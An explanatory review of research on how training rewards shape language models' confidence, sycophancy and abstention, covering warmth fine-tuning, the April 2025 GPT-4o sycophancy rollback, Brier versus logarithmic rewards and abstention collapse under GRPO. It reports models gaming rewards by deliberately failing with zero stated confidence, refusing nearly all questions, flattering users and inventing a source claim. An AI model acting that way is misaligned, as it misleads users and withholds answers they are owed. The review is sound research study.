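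Some of the damage probably has little to do with raters' preferences. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 before and after post-training and finds that the chat version's answers depend more on how a question is phrased. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The chat format may therefore inflate confidence regardless of what raters prefer.

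### Rewarding agreement with planted errors

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether an extreme form of approval pressure would quickly ruin calibration. He trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty. For comparison, he trained a second copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers and left a third untouched.

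On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school subjects and ethics, the expected calibration error was 0.097 for the untouched model, 0.099 for the copy trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the copy rewarded for agreeing. The copy rewarded for agreeing shifted towards overconfidence, but differences this small could easily be chance (p = 0.38 against the untouched model and 0.41 against the other copy). Its accuracy was also close to the untouched model's, at 54.9% compared with 55.6%. Sahoo's data do not show the "collapse" in the title, which describes where he thinks the trend leads.

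Sahoo attributes the weak effect partly to the model's resistance. Before training, it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and the training lasted only 750 steps with a KL penalty. The choice of measure may also matter. Sahoo measured the model's probabilities for options A to D on ordinary exam questions, but the reward depended on what it wrote to a user who had proposed a wrong answer. A model could learn to agree with such users without changing its probabilities on a neutral exam. In that case, calibration tests on neutral questions would not detect the dishonesty.

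### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did find large effects, without using any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, they fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to sound warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy and validating language while preserving the meaning and facts, then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

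The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average across four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap between the models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 5.2 points when the user expressed deference to the model.

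The researchers checked whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also fine-tuned three of the models in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were lower than the warm versions' in every condition. The warm models probably still had much of the knowledge they failed to use, which makes this a failure of honesty as well as accuracy. The study did not measure the models' confidence, so it doesn't show whether their calibration suffered.

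Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model may learn from human text that warmth and accommodation go together. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. All five models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, training for a pleasant style can make a model less accurate even if the developer never rewards a false statement, and a reward model that favours warmth could have the same effect.

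### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

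The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

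OpenAI's checks before release largely missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. User trials like this are a poor check on a model trained for approval, because the sycophancy that the training rewards also improves the trial results.

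OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The account does suggest that the balance between reward signals matters, since earlier training had also rewarded approval without this result. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, the company promised to revise its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later post, it said it would also treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well.

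### Overconfidence without raters

Correctness-only reinforcement learning (RLVR) also damages calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that during this kind of training on mathematics problems, models become more confident and their existing overconfidence gets worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several reward schemes on small open models and finds that the correctness-only reward generally produces the most overconfident models.

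Like RLHF, this training concentrates probability on whatever scores best. Raters who prefer confident answers make the problem worse, but replacing them with an answer key would remove only the part they add.

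## How does a reward for calibrated confidence work, and how well?

Correctness-only training leaves a model overconfident partly because the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues still checked answers against a key, but made the reward depend on stated confidence too. Their model gives an answer and q, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

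A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the model claims certainty, it gets 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. If it states zero confidence, it gets 0 either way.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The correctness part of the reward averages p, and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is the difference:

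p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. An honest report therefore receives an average reward of p², and one that overstates or understates confidence receives (q − p)² less. If p is 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for reporting 0.7 and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Under the correctness-only reward, both reports would average 0.7.

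Because p² rises with p, the model also has a reason to pick the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, reporting honest confidence earns an average of 0.49 on the first and 0.16 on the second.

The correctness term is essential. Without it, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could then earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. This happened when Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier term alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both a perfect 0. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, the model kept an accuracy of 62.0%.

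The combined reward gives the model less incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. Under correctness-only training, either improvement adds 0.10. The model still gains by improving on hard questions, but the gain is small and may be hard to detect during training.

### Why the logarithmic score can fail

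The logarithmic score, which is common in forecasting, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For any given answer, an honest q still minimises the expected penalty, but a problem arises when the model can also choose which answer to give.

The table shows the expected reward for an honest report when a right answer earns 1 and the developer subtracts one of the two penalties.

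| Chance of being right | With the Brier penalty | With the logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt at a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right loses 0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* puts the break-even chance of a correct answer at about 65%, so a model maximising this reward would deliberately fail every question where its chance was lower.

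Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At every confidence level, the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one must be no greater than the reward for being correct. With the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

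They tested the prediction on a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to guess the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. With the Brier score, it made real guesses and reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

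The collapse does not always occur on ordinary questions. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic score on their main question-answering task, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score, and they saw no sign of deliberate failure.

The other study did find deliberate failure on real datasets, using a smaller model (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters). On a modified question-answering set, the logarithmic score cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty also violated the condition, because an honest attempt then earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Accuracy on the hard questions fell to 10% with this reward. On one mathematics set, accuracy fell to almost zero under both rewards, and some of the model's replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

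With the ordinary Brier weight, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on each of these sets. A scaled-down logarithmic score that meets the condition for confidences above about 0.5% also avoided the collapse. But meeting the condition does not guarantee good training, because the proofs describe the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores also met the condition, yet it reduced accuracy on the easiest problems in that mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

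### Results on the training task

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question comes with eight paragraphs, and answering it normally requires combining facts from two of them. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model could therefore answer many of the questions only from memory or by guessing.

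The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. The researchers compared it with a copy trained only for correctness, which they asked for a confidence figure afterwards. They also trained another 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to estimate from the correctness-only model's output whether the answer was right.

The next table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. The HotpotQA columns cover 1,000 new questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and the last three columns average over six unfamiliar datasets.

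| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's confidence was close to 100% on nearly every question, but it was right only 63% of the time, which accounts for its calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term removed almost all of this error and lowered accuracy by less than one point, a difference well within the margin of error. Confidence also varied with the question, so the low ECE does not come from giving the average accuracy every time. On a held-out set with paragraphs missing, as in training, the ECE with the Brier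 term was somewhat higher at 0.08, compared with 0.54 for the correctness-only model.

The separate classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA. A developer who cares only about familiar questions could therefore get most of the benefit without changing how the main model trains, but would have to run a second large model.

Part of the improvement might have come from the written analysis instead of the reward. Damani and colleagues tested this by telling the trained model to skip the analysis, which raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer who skips the analysis can keep much of the gain while generating less than half as much text.

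### Results on unfamiliar questions

On the six unfamiliar datasets, training with the Brier term gave an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training and 0.40 for the untrained model. However, 0.21 is still seven times the ECE on HotpotQA. On a new kind of question, the model's confidence figures would be much better than before, but it would still be unwise to take them at face value.

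The average hides large differences between datasets, which the table lists from hardest to easiest for the model.

| Dataset | Accuracy with Brier term | ECE with Brier term | ECE, correctness only | ECE before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
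| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The errors are largest on the datasets where the model's accuracy was lowest and highest. On SimpleQA it was right 12% of the time, so an error of 0.34 has to be mostly overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time, so most of the error has to be underconfidence. The model's confidence seems to have changed less than its accuracy from one dataset to another. Calibration transferred almost fully from HotpotQA to TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy was similar.

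CommonsenseQA is also the one dataset on which the Brier term did clearly worse than correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues attribute the correctness-only model's low calibration error there to luck, since a model that always claims near-certainty will look calibrated on any dataset where it happens to be right about 90% of the time. The AUROC scores support this explanation: 0.73 with the Brier term and 0.50 without it. Still, a user who asked only easy questions would have found the overconfident model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

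One SimpleQA question asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. Both trained models named the wrong person, but the model rewarded only for correctness gave 100% confidence and the Brier-trained model gave 25%. The Brier-trained model's analysis also included a claim that the awarding society's website did not name the winner, although the model had not looked at the website. The reward scores only the answer and the stated confidence, so training can make the confidence more honest without making the analysis more accurate.

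The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals stayed close to 1, but on unfamiliar questions they often went over, which means the model's combined confidence in contradictory answers was too high. Even so, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence picked the right answer more often than a simple majority vote.

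### Mathematics and the warm-up problem

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. On these problems, the model's written analyses of uncertainty were often generic, so they also tried a supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had written the analysis. In the table below, the mathematics columns average over three sets of problems, and the columns for unfamiliar tasks average over five datasets from outside mathematics.

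| Model | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Brier term added | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then Brier term | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |
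| Same model, amended prompt | 72.5% | 0.09 | 0.75 | 49.8% | 0.21 |

The gains on mathematics are smaller than on HotpotQA. The Brier term cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier matched that figure and distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

The warm-up closed that gap, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped by about seven points. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often worked out the correct answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added a line to the prompt telling it not to insert numbers if the question was unrelated to mathematics, accuracy recovered to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit rather than lost knowledge. Some of the calibration advantage was also lost, and ECE on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The researchers suggest that a small KL penalty or more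 varied training data might prevent the problem.

### Other models and later tests

The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different family. Damani and colleagues reduced its ECE on HotpotQA to 0.09, compared with 0.38 under correctness-only training, with almost the same accuracy. On the newer Qwen3-8B the reduction was much smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23, and average ECE on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.29 to 0.17.

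Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for weak results on models like this. They first sampled answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and two other recent models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward. Its ECE fell because the model shifted between a few high confidence values until its average confidence was closer to its average accuracy. Its AUROC did not rise, so its confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

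They propose that the cause is how reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from the outputs it produces, so the push towards a confidence value is how often the model already states it, multiplied by how far its expected penalty falls below the model's average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can state either 0.9 or 0.3. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. If the model states each half the time, its average penalty is 0.39 and the push towards 0.3 is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036, some 25 times weaker, even though the gap between the two penalties is the same.

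Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values. For each question, the researchers sample 50 responses and give each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own outcome (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 still equals the success rate of 0.6. The model learns confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it does not imitate mistakes.

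Wang and colleagues report that this stage improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for five reinforcement learning methods on 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. This is a better result than that of Damani's warm-up. However, the diagnosis may not apply to every model or task, since Damani's run on Qwen3-8B raised AUROC on unfamiliar questions from 0.62 with correctness-only training to 0.71.

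Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, comparing Damani's reward, as the baseline, with their own method, which trains abstention directly. In the baseline, the model's answer counted only if its stated confidence reached a cut-off. Across a range of cut-offs, their own method consistently gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This comparison tests how useful the stated confidence is for deciding when to answer, rather than how well calibrated it is.

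The trained models described here all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with leading commercial models, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

Other researchers have changed the reward or built on it. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) mainly uses the absolute gap, rather than the squared gap, between the stated confidence and the answer's probability of being correct. An absolute penalty would create an incentive to exaggerate if it were measured against a single right-or-wrong outcome, but measuring against the probability avoids this. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps Damani's reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) takes the same reward as background for training models to reason about a distribution of possible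 answers, whereas Damani's model scores only the answer it gives.

### Longer answers

A single confidence score is of limited use for an answer several paragraphs long, because some statements may be right and others wrong. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each factual statement, rewarding scores that agree with an independent check of the facts. The model is meant to give a false statement a low score so that a reader can spot it, but training does not penalise the false statement itself.

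A reward that depends only on how well the confidence scores match the facts could, in principle, favour statements that are easy to score, including obviously false ones marked with zero confidence. In one of *LoVeC*'s test settings, the model only scores statements that are already written, so it cannot improve its results by changing what it says. In the other, the model writes and scores the statements in one pass, which is closer to how people use an assistant but lets the model choose what to state.

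### The dependence on checkable answers

All these methods need a way to judge what is right. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. For *LoVeC*, the developer needs to have every statement fact-checked. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* warns that marking errors can affect a model's confidence. Its theory covers only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong.

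Damani and colleagues' reward also had no term for raters' approval, so their training didn't test the confidence term against one. Even with an answer key, the confidence that earns the most reward can differ from the probability that the answer is true. One of their examples asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the stored answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Many people would accept that answer, but the training task required an exact match, so the expected reward was highest when the stated confidence equalled the chance that the checker would accept the wording.

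## What happens when a model is rewarded for saying "I don't know"?

A model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward answers every question. If it knows almost nothing about the lighthouse, it still names a year and gives a low confidence score. Abstention training teaches the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, so the developer has to decide how much to reward that reply.

### Scoring an abstention

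In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward guessing. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Under right-or-wrong grading, as under the correctness-only reward, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this grading.

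They recommend giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a penalty that the examiner chooses. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 this threshold is 50%, with λ = 3 it is 75%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

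Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state its threshold in the question, so that one model can adjust to it and do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, no model is best in general, because a bold model does better when the penalty is low and a cautious one does better when it is high. Kalai's team also wants the rule in mainstream tests, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many tests that reward guessing.

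Their proposal is about testing. Other researchers have used the same rule as a training reward.

### What training on the rule achieved

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set λ to 1 and used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

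The paper's worked example is a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. A two-valued reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, gives both replies −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. The three-valued reward gives them 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the other reply had been right, the rewards would have been 0 and 1, and the abstention's advantage would have been −1. Whether training encourages an abstention therefore depends on the model's other replies to that question.

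The researchers trained two open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used a larger language model to grade the answers against a key. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on new CRAG questions when it had web pages to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
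| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward halved wrong answers but also reduced right answers by 3.7 points. On a hard subset that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. Some of the benefit carried over to school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% before training to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly.

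The results without web pages are less impressive than they look. The main measure in Wei and colleagues' experiments is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that refuses every question scores 0. Qwen2.5-7B's average over four question sets rose from −38.7 to 5.7, but refusing every question would have produced 38.7 of those 44.4 points. The trained model abstained on 68.5% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. Refusing every question can't explain Llama's rise from 5.3 to 37.2 on CRAG with web pages, because it would have lowered the score to 0.

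The researchers also varied a, the reward for abstaining. With λ = 1, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so the threshold for answering is p = (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behaviour changed in the direction the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their measure also scores abstentions as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the experiment can't show.

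*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the abstention reward controls the trade-off. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

These rewards left out raters' approval, which would probably have pulled the other way, since Nahar's participants liked refusals less than false answers.

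### How a model can drift into refusing everything

Under the penalty rule, a rational test-taker would answer when their confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can instead push a model towards abstaining on every question, including those it would almost certainly get right.

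For the proof to hold, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below the threshold. The model must also decide whether to answer through a mechanism shared by all questions, based on a bounded signal of how likely it is to be right. Finally, abstaining must be an action the model takes during training. If any of these conditions is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the class of models analysed.

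Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. A fifth of the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with a 25% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.725 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.125, so answering everything loses an average of 2.36 points per question. The quickest way for the model to stop the losses is to answer every kind of question less often. It then also withholds answers to easy questions, because the same mechanism controls whether it answers either kind.

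Training could still teach the model to tell the two groups apart, since answering the easy questions would earn points. But the model can learn which questions are worth answering only by trying to answer them, and by then it rarely tries.

The learning signal fades as the model answers less often. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v), where training adjusts the number v. A small change in v changes this probability by σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) times as much. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to v is this factor multiplied by the average gain or loss from answering. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

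The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour with a strength of β(v₀ − v) multiplied by the same factor, where v₀ is the starting value of v. The table continues the example with β at 0.01, an initial answer rate of 88%, and a single v for all questions.

| Chance of answering | Reward's push towards refusing | KL penalty's pull back |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.00065 |
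| 0.01% | 0.00024 | 0.000011 |

The KL penalty's pull toward the original model is always much weaker than the reward's push toward refusing, and both shrink to zero as the model stops answering. In this example, refusing every question raises the reward by about 2.07 points per question and adds only 0.02 in KL penalty, because the original model already had a 12% chance of refusing. A penalty that measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one, would grow without limit as answers vanished. Che and colleagues show that this penalty would preserve some answers, but standard RLHF doesn't use it.

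The collapse is also easy to miss. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. Under the theory, the model can recover, but this can take an extremely long time.

### How group normalisation can erase the penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which causes a separate problem once answers become rare, because it can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose a group of eight replies has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, with a penalty of 4.5. The average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49, or about −2.65. The advantage is the same with a penalty of 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. A lone right answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +2.65.

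Normalised training counts right and wrong answers equally, as if λ were 1, which lowers the threshold for answering to a 50% chance of success. Under the designed rule with λ at 4.5, answering a question with a 60% chance of success loses 1.2 points on average, so the model should abstain, but normalised training pushes it to answer. The same happens for every question with a chance of success between 50% and 82%.

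This applies when the model answers much less often than once per group. At higher answer rates, normalisation changes the speed of training but keeps the designed threshold. On questions between 50% and 82%, the two effects oppose each other, and the answer rate can settle near one answer per group. Group size would then determine how often the model abstains. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the drift towards refusal.

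### The collapse in real models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. For the model, 80% of the questions were hard (a 15% to 35% chance of answering correctly) and 20% were easy (at least a 90% chance). They restricted the first token of each reply to two options, one to answer and one to refuse, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They then tracked 500 easy questions held out from training.

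Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.008. It stayed near zero in all three runs until training ended at step 8,000. The model could still produce the right answers, and did so 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was exactly zero and the KL penalty's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as the theory predicts.

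A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end the median probability was back at 1.0, though the average was only 0.65. A developer who had stopped after 5,000 steps would have seen a model that refused nearly everything.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers built the question mix to meet their first condition. They also gave the model only two options for its first token, which is simpler than an ordinary refusal. They did not test free-form refusals, which a model can phrase in many ways and reach after some reasoning.

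### An adjusted reward

Another team produced excessive refusal unintentionally. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstentions rose rapidly early in training while accuracy fell, which the team calls the "abstention trap".

They traced it to the makeup of the groups. Most of the groups from which the model could learn anything about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to find the right answers. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the replies get the same reward and the model can't learn anything from them.

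The adjusted reward depends on whether any reply in the group was right. If at least one was, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none was, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, part of the data uses the adjusted reward and the rest uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which groups without a right answer have no effect. In the second stage, all the data uses the adjusted reward.

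The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions and on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset not used in training. The remaining replies are abstentions.

| Training | NaturalQuestions right | Wrong | BioASQ right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
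| Adjusted reward, two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

The final model trained with the fixed reward abstained on 53.6% of the questions in NaturalQuestions, while the Qwen version abstained on 83.0%.

The adjusted reward produced more right answers and more wrong ones than the fixed reward. On NaturalQuestions, 60% of the extra answers were right, which is a gain if the threshold is 50% but a loss if it is 75%. On BioASQ, 77% were right, which is a gain at either threshold.

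The adjusted reward also has no penalty that a developer can set. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and gives eight answers, at least one will be right 94% of the time. The question would then count as answerable, and the reward would penalize abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. A developer of a medical assistant would probably want the model to abstain on such a question.

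### Why other runs did not collapse

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their proof and the success of Wei and colleagues, who used λ = 1. Normalisation can't distort a penalty that is already 1, and web pages may have made the models accurate enough to answer everything without losing points overall. Llama's accuracy fits this explanation, since it was right 60.3% of the time when the two-valued reward made it answer nearly everything.

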